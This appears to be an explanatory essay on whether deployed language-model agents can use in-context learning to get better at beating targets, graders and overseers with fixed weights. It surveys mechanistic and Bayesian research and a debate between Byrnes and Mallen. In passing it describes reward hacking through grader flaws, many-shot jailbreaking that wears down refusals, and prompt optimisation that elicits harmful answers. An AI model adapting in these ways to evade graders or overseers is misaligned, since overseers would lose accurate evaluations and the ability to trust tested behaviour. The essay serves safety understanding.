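# Can in-context learning let deployed AI models adapt adversarially without training?

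## What it means to adapt without training

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour that comes from the text the model reads, while the model itself stays the same. For example, a model shown a few items sorted under a made-up labelling scheme will often label the next one correctly. AI safety researchers care about this because developers test a model before they release it, and those tests are only reassuring if the released model behaves like the tested one. A model that has spent a week attacking the same server, and can read notes on every attempt, may act quite differently from the one the testers saw. Researchers disagree about how differently, and about whether such a model can get better at beating the people and programs meant to check it.

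### How a fixed model changes its behaviour

A large language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, usually billions of them. Training determines the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

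A deployed model's weights stay fixed while the text it reads grows, and its output depends on both. The text a model can read at one moment is its context, and the context window is the limit on its size. In *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, Anthropic calls the window a "working memory" and lists a size of one million tokens for its current models. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the context fills up.

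The software keeps intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. For every earlier token, it stores two lists of numbers at each layer (a "key" and a "value") that the model uses to process later tokens. This store of activations is called the key-value cache. Based on figures in *MosaicKV* (2026), a paper about serving models with long contexts, eight simultaneous million-token requests to the small open model LLaMA-3.1-8B need a terabyte of cache, 64 times the size of the weights. The cache contains no information beyond the text and the weights, so software can discard it and rebuild it from them.

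Chain of thought is text that a model writes while working toward an answer, and it becomes part of the context. Within a single forward pass, information only moves up the layers, so the number of layers limits how many reasoning steps can follow one another. Once the model has written down a conclusion, the next pass can start with it at the bottom layer and build on it. People disagree about whether this can amount to real learning, for instance in the discussion under Steven Byrnes's essay *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*.

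An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, the software executes it and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next command. A trajectory is the record of what the agent saw and did in one attempt at a task. An agent that has failed ten times can read all ten trajectories before its eleventh attempt, provided they still fit in the context window and the session hasn't ended.

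Developers have built ways around both limits. Compaction replaces the older part of a long context with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which the model writes the summary itself, and OpenAI's *Compaction* documents a similar feature. A summary can leave things out, so the model can use a lesson from its third attempt on its three-hundredth only if every summary in between kept it.

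Persistent memory carries text across sessions. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a model can create, edit and delete files, then read them weeks later. Its listed uses include applying lessons from past feedback to new tasks. The tool also adds a standing instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else, and to assume that the context "might be reset at any moment". The developer stores the files, and the developer's software carries out each edit the model requests. The model therefore starts a new session by reading what it wrote in earlier ones, even though its weights haven't changed.

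### What counts as adversarial adaptation

Researchers describe all this with a piece of notation from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write the policy of an agent at its t-th attempt in essentially this form:

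π(a | q, Cₜ; θ), where Cₜ = [φ(τ₁, r₁), φ(τ₂, r₂), …, φ(τₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)]

Here a is the agent's action, q is the task description and θ is the weights. Each τ is a past trajectory, and each r is the reward or other feedback that followed it. The function φ turns an attempt and its feedback into text. For example, it might copy the raw record or summarize it as a one-line lesson. Compaction and memory notes are both choices of φ. The weights θ have no subscript t because they never change. Only the context C changes from one attempt to the next, and the probabilities of the agent's actions change with it. When performance improves as a result, researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

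Adaptation is adversarial when the improvement disadvantages someone. Adversarial adaptation without training requires that the model's weights stay fixed, that its success against a target, grader or overseer increases, and that the accumulated context causes the increase.

Deployed models usually have fixed weights, but there are exceptions. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) concerns models that edit their own weights, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) cites systems that keep training during deployment. Such systems may turn out to be more worrying than models with fixed weights, but they are a different problem. That problem is easier in one respect, because whoever holds the weights can compare them with an earlier copy and see that something has changed.

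The opponent can be a target, a grader or an overseer. A target is whatever the agent attacks, such as a server or another model's safeguards. A grader scores the agent's work, and an agent that raises its score through a flaw in the grader, without doing the task, is reward hacking. An overseer watches for bad behaviour. Adaptation can be adversarial whatever the motive. A security firm's agent that gets better at breaking into a client's test network is adapting adversarially, even though everyone involved has approved the work.

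The condition people most often skip is that the accumulated context must have caused the improvement. An agent's success rate can also rise because the provider swapped in a newer model, the operator allowed it more time, or the target's defences got worse. The natural check is to wipe the context and rerun the same agent under otherwise identical conditions. If the success rate falls back to where it started, the context caused the improvement.

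### Four grades of adaptation

"Getting better through context" can mean at least four things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. Suppose an automatic grader scores a coding agent's work.

The most modest form of adaptation is recalling a fact. For example, an agent might read a note from an earlier session that the grader only looks at the final output file, and act on it. Its success rate may jump, even though it only looked something up.

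Selecting a skill takes slightly more. The model's training data included many grader exploits, and after two failed attempts it can identify this grader as a familiar kind, so it uses an exploit it had already learned. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning largely this way, as a means of activating knowledge from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

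The next grade is improving from feedback. The agent tries something, sees its score, and shifts towards what scored well. If the scores had been reversed, the agent would have moved in the other direction. An agent that improves just as much whatever the scores are is doing something else, probably selecting a skill.

The most ambitious form of adaptation is finding a strategy that was in neither the training data nor the context. It is also the hardest to demonstrate, because nobody can search everything a large model trained on, and because a new combination of old parts could be considered either new or old. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, cite three studies in which models generalised only to a limited extent beyond their training tasks. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* similarly concludes that in-context learning qualifies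 as learning mathematically but generalises poorly to unseen tasks. Much of this evidence comes from controlled problems such as fitting equations to data, so it is weak evidence about a frontier agent with tools and a month of notes.

Some evidence suggests that at least part of this division exists inside the network. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, studied models of 3 to 34 billion parameters on simple text classification. They found that some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, help a model recognise which set of labels the task uses, while largely different heads help it work out which label goes with which text. This matches the grades above only roughly, because the models learned from worked examples and never from the results of their own attempts.

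All four grades can satisfy the definition of adversarial adaptation. An exploit that the agent looked up in its own notes harms whoever runs the grader as much as one it invented. The grades differ in how far the adaptation can go. Recall and selection are limited to what somebody already knew or a training document already contained. An agent that improves from feedback can tune itself to a defence nobody has written about, and one that discovers strategies can beat defences whose designers had covered every known attack.

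### Why a baseline is needed

Suppose an attack works 2% of the time, and an agent tries it 50 times, carrying nothing over from one try to the next. The chance that every try fails is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. The agent learns nothing during the run, and its chance on a 51st try is still 2%. But the log will probably show a string of failures and then a success, which looks very much as if the agent improved by persisting.

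This is repeated sampling. The chance of at least one success in K independent tries, each with success rate p, is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. When p is 1%, 90 tries give about a 60% chance of at least one success, although each try is no more effective than the first. They add that the formula may not describe attacks that adapt or requests that differ in difficulty.

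Adaptation shows only as a rise in the success rate per attempt. If a second agent does learn, and its rate climbs steadily from 2% on the first try to 10% on the fiftieth, its chance of at least one success is about 96%, compared with 64% for the agent that learned nothing. Both agents will probably get in eventually, so a single success is not enough to tell them apart. That takes many runs with and without the accumulated context, especially when success rates are low. To distinguish a 4% rate from a 2% rate at the usual levels of significance and statistical power, a tester needs roughly 1,100 independent attempts in each condition. Few incident reports will contain that much evidence.

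Differences in difficulty also make success rate a misleading measure of learning. If an agent faces a mixed set of targets, it succeeds on the easy ones first, and its success rate on the rest can drop even while its skill is growing. If the easy ones happen to come last, the agent seems to learn when it hasn't.

Mirtaheri and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the agent with a stateless baseline, which was the same agent running the same tasks without any retained experience. They scored only the first round of attempts at each task, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. With the weights of a 9-billion-parameter model frozen, the best way of keeping past attempts in context raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%. The tasks, such as fixing code and repairing database queries, involved no opponent, but the result shows that context raised success per attempt. A claim of adversarial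 adaptation needs the same kind of comparison.

Any comparison should also account for computation, because agents with memory tend to do more work per task, and extra work improves results on its own. In *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) re-examined three systems that build a library of reusable tools or lemmas without any training. When a plain prompted model was given the same amount of computation, the systems' advantage in accuracy often disappeared or reversed. The paper examined one system in detail, a theorem prover called LEGO-Prover, and found no evidence that it directly reused its stored lemmas, so the fact that an agent stores lessons doesn't show that it uses them.

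### Three positions and three questions

One position is that models learn in context. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) report in *Reward Is Enough* that a model's answers improve as its past attempts and their scores accumulate in its context, and they regard this as reinforcement learning without training. A second position is that context only draws on what training put in the weights, which is where Byrnes argues that a model's understanding has to be. The third is that agents sharing a memory adapt as a group, even if no single model does, because each agent starts from what the previous one found.

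They differ on three questions. The first is whether feedback directs the change. A model that improves just as much when its scores are false, as Kwon and colleagues largely found, is hardly learning from those scores. The second is how long the improvement lasts, since a gain that fades after twenty attempts is much less worrying to a defender than one that compounds over thousands. The third is whether context can change a model's aims as well as its skill, because an agent that gets better at attacks its operator asked for poses a different danger from one that picks up a new goal from its own notes.

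## The case that models learn in context

Fixed weights don't rule out learning. The code behind a spreadsheet's line-fitting function never changes, but the line it draws depends on the data someone pastes in. A language model could work in the same way. Training would have put a learning procedure into the weights, and the context would supply the data for that procedure to work on. People who hold that models learn in context can point to several such procedures, some of which researchers found in trained models and some of which they built by hand to show that a transformer could run them. (A transformer is the kind of network behind nearly all current language models.)

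### Induction heads

The simplest procedure is a copying rule. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a story mentions the invented town of "Port Zelmar" and the word "Port" appears again ten pages later, an induction head makes "Zelmar" the likely next word.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how two heads in different layers produce this behaviour. A "previous token head" in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position holding "Zelmar" also carries the information that "Port" came before. When "Port" appears again, the induction head in a later layer attends to the "Zelmar" position because it carries this information, and raises the probability that "Zelmar" comes next. A model with only one layer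 can't do this, because the induction head needs the output of the previous token head.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it doesn't depend on memorised phrases. Olsson and colleagues also proposed that larger models use a fuzzy version, which matches things that are similar but not identical. They gave examples of the same heads helping with translation by matching a word to its counterpart in another language. In an agent's context, a fuzzy rule would make the model more likely to repeat the command that last followed a similar error message.

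Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 models through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This ability appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the ability appeared at that time too. In small models made only of attention layers, disabling heads gave strong causal evidence that induction heads produce most of this ability. For large models, the researchers rated their evidence for the same conclusion as medium and only correlational.

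Later experiments on somewhat bigger models have partly filled this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting new token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but got much worse. Disabling an equal number of other heads made little difference.

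But some tasks require more than copying. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes few-shot learning (learning from a few worked examples) mainly to "function vector" heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also reports that removing function vector heads hurts few-shot learning more than removing induction heads does. In two of the three model designs it compared, however, induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting the later tokens of a text. So a model seems to have several mechanisms for using its context, and which one matters depends on the test.

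Even the copying circuit can do a little statistical estimation. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can combine evidence from exact and partial matches. The circuit effectively counts what followed exact matches when its attention is sharp, and also gives weight to partial matches when its attention is more spread out, much as older statistical language models did when exact matches were rare.

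### Gradient descent in a forward pass

Gradient descent is the method used to train neural networks. It measures the network's error, works out which small change to the weights would reduce the error fastest, makes that change and repeats. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows, with a short derivation, that one attention layer can produce the same prediction as one step of gradient descent on the examples in its context.

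Say the context holds N examples, each an input vector xᵢ with a numerical answer yᵢ, and the model has to predict the answer for a new input x_q. A linear model predicts w·x, where w is a list of adjustable weights. Its squared error on the examples is

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and the gradient of this error is Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. Starting from w = 0, one step of size η (eta) against the gradient gives

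w₁ = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

so the prediction for the new input is

w₁·x_q = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)

An attention head computes something very similar. It compares a "query" vector q from the current token with the key kᵢ of each earlier token, then adds up the values vᵢ, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Standard attention first passes the match scores through a softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention omits this step, so its output is Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·q). If the key is xᵢ, the value is ηyᵢ and the query is x_q, this is exactly the prediction above. The layer computes the answer that a linear model would give after one step of training directly from the examples, without storing w₁.

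With two examples, (1,0) → 2 and (0,1) → 3, and η = 1, the step gives w₁ = (2,3). The prediction for (1,1) is then 2 + 3 = 5, which is right if the rule is "twice the first number plus three times the second".

A third example, (1,1) → 5, would fit the same rule and add no new information, but the sum would still include it. With η = 1, the prediction for (1,0) would become 2 + 0 + 5 = 7, although the context contains the correct answer of 2. Reducing the step size to η = 1/3 gives 7/3, which is closer but still wrong. A single step doesn't correct for the third example's overlap with the other two, but more steps do, because each one starts from the errors that remain. A second step brings the prediction to 20/9, or about 2.22, and a third to about 2.15. Every further step removes a third of the remaining error, so getting within 0.01 of the right answer takes ten steps in total.

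In this construction each step takes one layer, so the number of layers limits how many steps fit into one forward pass.

This shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on thousands of random problems of this kind, each with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. After training, a single linear attention layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step. Its weights also matched the ones the researchers had worked out by hand, apart from a difference in scale. On inputs larger than any in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse together. This is good evidence that they were doing the same thing, since a layer that had found another route to the right answers would probably have failed differently.

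Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, which speeds up the kind of slow correction seen in the example with three points. When inputs and answers came as separate tokens, the first layer of a two-layer model learned to copy each answer to the position of its input. This copying, which induction heads also do, prepared the data for the second layer to take a single step of gradient descent.

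*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one step of gradient descent. But deployed models use softmax attention. According to *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023), the output of a softmax attention layer matches the prediction of a different learner, which transforms its inputs before fitting them.

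Nobody has shown that large language models learn in context by gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared the two in LLaMa-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, and found that examples in the context changed its outputs differently from gradient descent on the same examples. They called the equivalence an open hypothesis. Large models can fit curves to data in a prompt. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 on linear and nonlinear problems alongside standard statistical methods and found the language models capable, but their good predictions don't show which algorithm they used.

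### Context as a change to the weights

In July 2025, Dherin, Munn and colleagues asked in *Learning without training* what change to a model's weights would have the same effect as its context.

In each block of a transformer, an attention layer gathers information from the context and passes the result to a small feedforward network, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Call the attention output for the current token *a* when there is no context, and *a_C* when there is. To make the network behave without the context as it does with it, W has to change by some ΔW such that (W + ΔW)a = W a_C. The smallest change that achieves this is

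ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by *a* confirms this, because aᵀa cancels ‖a‖² and leaves W(a_C − a), which is the missing difference. ΔW has rank one, meaning that it is a single column times a single row. Adding it to W changes the output for inputs along *a* but not for inputs at right angles to *a*. For instance, if W is the 2×2 identity matrix, *a* is (1,0) and *a_C* is (1,1), then ΔW has a single nonzero entry. The patched matrix turns (1,0) into (1,1), as the context did, and still maps (0,1) to itself.

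The claim is only that running the model with the context gives the same output as running it with patched weights. The model's stored weights don't change when it reads the context. In a ten-layer transformer, Dherin and colleagues found that the two outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

In December 2025, Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the formula to every token position, every block and a more realistic arrangement of layers. Real blocks add a layer's input back to its output and rescale the numbers along the way. With these features included, the change for the token at position i becomes

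ΔWᵢ = W(gᵢ − f)fᵀ / ‖f‖²

where f and gᵢ are everything the feedforward network receives without and with the context. A second adjustment, to a vector of constants that the network adds at the end, accounts for the rest of the effect. The update is still rank one. Innocenti and Achour tested it only on small regression problems, but Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, proved a version that covers the designs behind the Gemma, Llama and Mistral models.

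The identity holds for any context, whether or not it helps, so it doesn't show that every prompt trains the model a little. Goldwaser and colleagues checked their version of it on Google's Gemma 3 with a prompt asking for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The prompt contained no examples and gave the model nothing to get better at, yet the patched model, without seeing the prompt, reproduced the original's output almost perfectly. A memory file full of false notes also corresponds to a rank-one patch, and that patch makes the model worse.

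Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the identity holds even for an untrained network with random weights. They also show that the patches for a growing context can be written as steps of gradient descent, but warn that this is partly just algebra, because any sequence of additions can take that form with a suitably chosen error function. The formula alone is therefore not evidence that a model improves with experience.

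For any single output token, reading a context can be exactly equivalent to having edited weights, which answers the objection that a model with fixed weights can't do what a retrained model could. But the equivalence holds only token by token, because the required edit depends on the token the model is currently processing. Software would have to recompute the edit at every step, and in general no single edit can exactly replace a whole context.

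Dherin and colleagues found better evidence of learning in a model trained on regression problems, where examples in the context had much the same effect as training on them. They computed the patches produced by a growing list of examples, and separately fine-tuned the same weights on the same examples. On this task, where training clearly helps, the patches and the fine-tuning reduced the error on new inputs at a similar rate and changed the weights in similar directions.

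### Context as evidence

The Bayesian account describes what in-context learning achieves and leaves open which mechanism achieves it. In this view, training gives the model a stock of hypotheses about the text it might be reading, along with a starting probability for each, and the context shifts probability between them. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write this for a concept c, its alternative c′ and a context x:

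log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The log odds after reading are the log odds beforehand plus the weight of the evidence. In principle each new example adds a bit more evidence, but behaviour does not change steadily. Suppose the starting odds of c are 1 to 999 and each example triples them. The probability of c is still below 3% after three examples, but it reaches 42% after six and 95% after nine. Somebody who tested the model with three examples would conclude that the context hardly mattered.

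Bigelow and colleagues found this S-shaped pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it up to 128 examples of answers from personas it normally avoids, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in character. Each additional example added less evidence than the one before, but the switch was still sudden. They could also move the switching point by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, which their equation treats as a change in the starting odds. The fitted equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. Those data covered the same personas with the vector added at different strengths, so the result doesn't show that the equation would predict an unfamiliar concept equally well.

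The equation could also explain many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of examples overcomes a model's refusals. The refusals may appear reliable until shortly before they fail.

There is also evidence that something like Bayesian updating happens inside the network. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, which are simple random machines that emit letters according to a hidden internal state. Predicting the next letter as well as possible requires a running estimate of how likely each internal state is, called a belief state. The researchers designed 30 of the machines for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen those in training.

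A simple linear readout of the models' activations recovered the correct belief state with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 would be perfect. The models also used this information, since replacing it with an unrelated belief state badly damaged their predictions, while replacing it with the right one did not. The models therefore had to work out from the letters alone what kind of machine was producing them, and keep track of its state. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that in-context learning is only looking things up. But Balcells and colleagues chose machines that the models could predict well, and the learning was slow, with predictions taking 5,000 to 10,000 letters to level off.

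Models do much worse when they have to state their beliefs in words. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models for explicit probabilities as evidence came in, using games of twenty questions about animals and an invented science of fictional proteins. The models generally violated Bayes' rule. Once they could reason in writing and run code, they improved drastically and came close to the right answer even on problems with no exact formula.

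These results are compatible because models are trained to predict the next token, and reporting a calibrated probability is a separate skill. The results with reasoning and code are probably more relevant to deployed agents. An agent attacking a server can usually run programs, so it can keep a table of what it has tried and calculate from it.

The Bayesian account leaves the sceptics their main reply, since in this picture context can only shift belief towards hypotheses that training made available.

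### Learning from scores

In most of these studies, the context shows the model the right answers or the true next token. An attacker rarely sees either, and usually has to rely on in-context reinforcement learning from the scores of its own attempts. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) offers a theory of how this kind of learning could work.

Policy gradient methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that make actions more likely in proportion to their reward. The classic version, REINFORCE, updates the weights θ after N attempts as follows:

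θ ← θ + (η/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − b) ∇ log π(yᵢ|x)

Here x is the prompt, yᵢ is an attempt, rᵢ is its score and b is a baseline, usually the average score. The last factor is the direction in weight space that makes the attempt more likely. Attempts that scored above average become more likely, and those that scored below it become less likely.

Kaneko and Baldwin prove that an attention layer can do something analogous with scored attempts in its context. They choose the layer's weights so that the attention each attempt receives equals its score. The layer then changes the model's internal state h to

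h + (η/N) Σᵢ rᵢ yᵢ

where yᵢ now stands for a vector that represents the attempt. The state moves towards the attempts that scored well. If three attempts scored 2, 5 and 8, raw scores would pull the state towards all three, including the worst. With the average subtracted, the weights become −3, 0 and 3, so the state moves away from the worst attempt and towards the best, as it would under REINFORCE.

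The match is exact only under strong assumptions. The model must have a single layer of linear attention, the average score must be subtracted from each score, and the map from internal state to output must be the identity, which changes nothing. The theory also assumes that moving the state towards an attempt makes that attempt more likely. Real models break several of these conditions. For example, the version Kaneko and Baldwin derive for softmax attention gives every attempt a positive weight, so even a terrible one pulls the model slightly towards it. They present the theorem as proof that a transformer could work this way. They also prove a limit on how far one such update can shift the output probabilities, but neither result guarantees that scores keep rising.

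Their experiments suggest that real models do something similar. They put eight scored attempts in the context of five open models and measured how the probability of each attempt changed. The correlation between score and change ranged from 0.44 to 0.74 across models and tasks, and it vanished when they shuffled the scores. The prompt listed the attempts from worst to best, so a preference for recent text might explain some of the effect. However, the correlation weakened when they erased the model's internal representation of the scores, so the scores themselves seem to matter.

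Over ten rounds, scores rose quickly and then levelled off in all eight models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. This part of the case is still in dispute because Kwon and colleagues found that false scores often help just as much as true ones.

### Amodei's argument from practice

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the case without this theory. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said, "There's real learning that happens in context." He compared it to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term", and estimated that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning.

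Amodei's best example is programming. A new employee might need six months to learn a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context and start work. He thinks that training at scale and in-context learning together "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he said he wasn't sure and there might be gaps. Anthropic is also working on models that keep learning on the job, but he expects to get most of the way there without them.

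Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, replied that programming is a special case, because the code contains most of what a programmer needs to know. Patel's video editors spend months learning his tastes and those of his audience, and he has found no way to help a model improve at this work the way he could help an employee. He also mentioned reports that models get worse as their contexts grow. Amodei answered that this can happen when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones, and he called longer contexts an engineering problem.

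Amodei's company sells these models, and an interview is weaker evidence than an experiment. His example also mixes different kinds of adaptation, because a model that reads a codebase and then finds the right function may only be recalling a fact. Even so, if Patel is right about why programming is special, his objection gives defenders little reassurance. Attacking a computer system is much more like programming than video editing, because the target returns an error message or some other response to each attempt. The agent's software records these responses automatically, so most of what the agent needs to learn from may already be in writing.

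### What the theories leave open

The most precise results come from models much simpler than those in use. The exact match with gradient descent requires linear attention and simple regression problems, and the exact match with REINFORCE requires an even simpler model. The weight-update identity covers modern architectures, but it holds for useless contexts as well as useful ones. Experiments on larger models find signs of learning, such as belief states that follow the evidence, but mostly in open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. None of this work identifies the procedure, if there is one, that a frontier agent follows as it reads a month of its own notes. Unlike a list of scored examples, those notes would mix successes, failures, tool output and old instructions.

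None of these procedures is inherently adversarial, either. Gradient descent reduces whatever error it is applied to, and a policy gradient raises whatever score it is given. Kaneko and Baldwin used the same method to find prompts that help a model with school mathematics and prompts that get it to give harmful answers, changing only what the score measured.

Some of the language in this field can make the procedures sound more sinister than they are. von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers "mesa-optimizers", an AI safety term for learned systems that are themselves optimising for something. In their experiments, the transformers optimised for low squared error on a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues worried more about the future, warning that in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate what a model will do after a long context, and that it would be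 an obvious way for hidden optimisation to arise, whether or not it happens today. For an agent to use such a procedure against somebody, the aim has to come from elsewhere, such as the operator's instructions, a flawed grader, habits from training or the agent's own notes.

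## The case that context only draws on what training supplied

A spreadsheet's line-fitting function learns from whatever data someone pastes in, but it can only fit lines. Sceptics think language models have a similar limit, because training fixes the range of ideas a model can work with and the context only picks among them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in detail in his 2026 essay *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* and the discussion beneath it. He claims that a model can use a set of ideas fluently only if those ideas are in its weights. He does not claim that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence.

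### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes's examples of what he considers real learning include AlphaZero, a program that became expert at board games by playing against itself, and a person who spends 20 years in a new career. In both cases, the learners build on early lessons and develop ways of thinking that nobody taught them. Byrnes distinguishes this from keeping track of information. He thinks no system of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert, because understanding the notes would itself take years of study.

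His second premise is that information only moves up through the network's layers within a forward pass, so layer 4 can't use anything that layer 5 worked out. The network can process many parts of a textbook in parallel, but when one idea builds on another, it has to work them out in order, and each step uses up some of the layers. Suppose, for illustration, that a model needs two layers to build each new idea from the one below it. A model with 40 layers could then work through 20 such ideas in one pass, with no layers left to use the last one.

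Using an idea learned in training takes much less computation than using one introduced in the context. A model trained on thousands of pages about matrices can form a useful representation of the word "matrix" in its first few layers. Without that training, it would have to assemble the word's meaning from the definition in the context, and then do the same for everything defined in terms of it.

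The third premise is that the model must interpret the context anew on every forward pass. The weights don't change between passes, so a difficult page is no easier to process on the thousandth pass than on the first. The key-value cache doesn't remove this limit, because later tokens can use what layer 10 computed about an earlier token only from layer 11 upwards.

Byrnes combines these premises in a thought experiment. Someone trains a model on data without any linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, or anything that depends on it. They then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and ask it tricky questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. An eigenvector, for example, is a vector that a given matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line. That definition doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what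 a matrix does to a vector, and explaining that requires other unfamiliar terms.

A human student would also be lost at first. But her brain changes as she studies, so after a few weeks she can understand a sentence that used to be gibberish and build on it. Byrnes thinks she learns mainly through this change and that her notes are optional. If she could send the notes back to herself at the start of the course, they wouldn't help much.

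He does allow for a little learning in context, citing von Oswald and colleagues' finding that a forward pass can imitate a few steps of gradient descent. He accepts that a model might match what people can learn in a minute but denies that it could match what they learn in years.

The essay's title refers to a related claim about a transformer trained on the complete record of another program learning a video game, from random moves to skilled play. Byrnes expects the transformer to copy the kinds of play in the record and then stop improving, while the original program would keep getting better. An ideal imitator that could search every possible algorithm would find the program's learning rule and continue from where the record ended. A transformer is limited to what a forward pass can compute, and Byrnes doubts that this includes millions of steps of the program's learning algorithm.

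In the discussion, he suggested testing this by cutting off the record while the program is still playing badly and seeing whether the transformer goes on to play better than anything it was shown. He had looked at three papers on this sort of training and found no convincing case of a transformer doing so.

### Mallen's reply

Alex Mallen, another contributor to the discussion, objected that the limit on layers applies to one forward pass, whereas a model that writes uses thousands. Each time it produces a token, a result from the last layer becomes an input to the first. A 40-layer model that writes 500 tokens can therefore perform up to 20,000 sequential steps. It could use several hundred tokens to work out what a matrix is, write down a clear explanation, and build on that explanation for the next idea.

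On this view, the cache does much the same job as updated weights. By the end of a well-written explanation, the early layers may have formed a good representation of the new idea, which later passes can retrieve. Mallen thought reinforcement learning could encourage this. Models trained on long problems might learn to write notes that suit their own early layers, try several explanations of an idea, and detect when one isn't working. He agreed that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it.

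Byrnes answered that a model's written reasoning just adds to the textbooks, forming an "extended textbook" that the model still has only one pass to understand before choosing each new token. The real textbooks probably already explain that a matrix represents a transformation. If the model can't understand that, he sees no reason a similar sentence of its own would help. He thinks no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never trained on linear algebra.

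Written text also limits how much a model can pass to its later steps. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers. The model has to spell out an insight over many tokens and then reconstruct it by reading them. This supports Byrnes's case somewhat, but it can't be decisive, because people also pass difficult ideas to one another in words.

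Byrnes and Mallen mainly disagree about how many layers a model needs to read a new idea when the explanation is as good as possible. Byrnes thinks the number grows with every unfamiliar idea the new one builds on, until no model has enough layers. Mallen thinks good notes might keep it low, since a reader doesn't always need the whole derivation to use the result. A person can use a formula correctly without being able to prove it, though extending the theory behind it is harder.

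So the untested premise is that no explanation would be good enough. Mallen conceded that if this were true, it would rule out learning linear algebra in context. After the exchange he was slightly less confident that a suitable text could exist, but still found it plausible for models in the near future. Byrnes said that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. It would be expensive, because it requires training a large model from scratch on data with much of modern physics, engineering and computer science removed.

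Mallen also questioned how much the answer matters. He thought AI systems might be able to automate AI research without learning anything as deep as linear algebra, because they could still find plenty of useful results using concepts from training.

### A model from 1930

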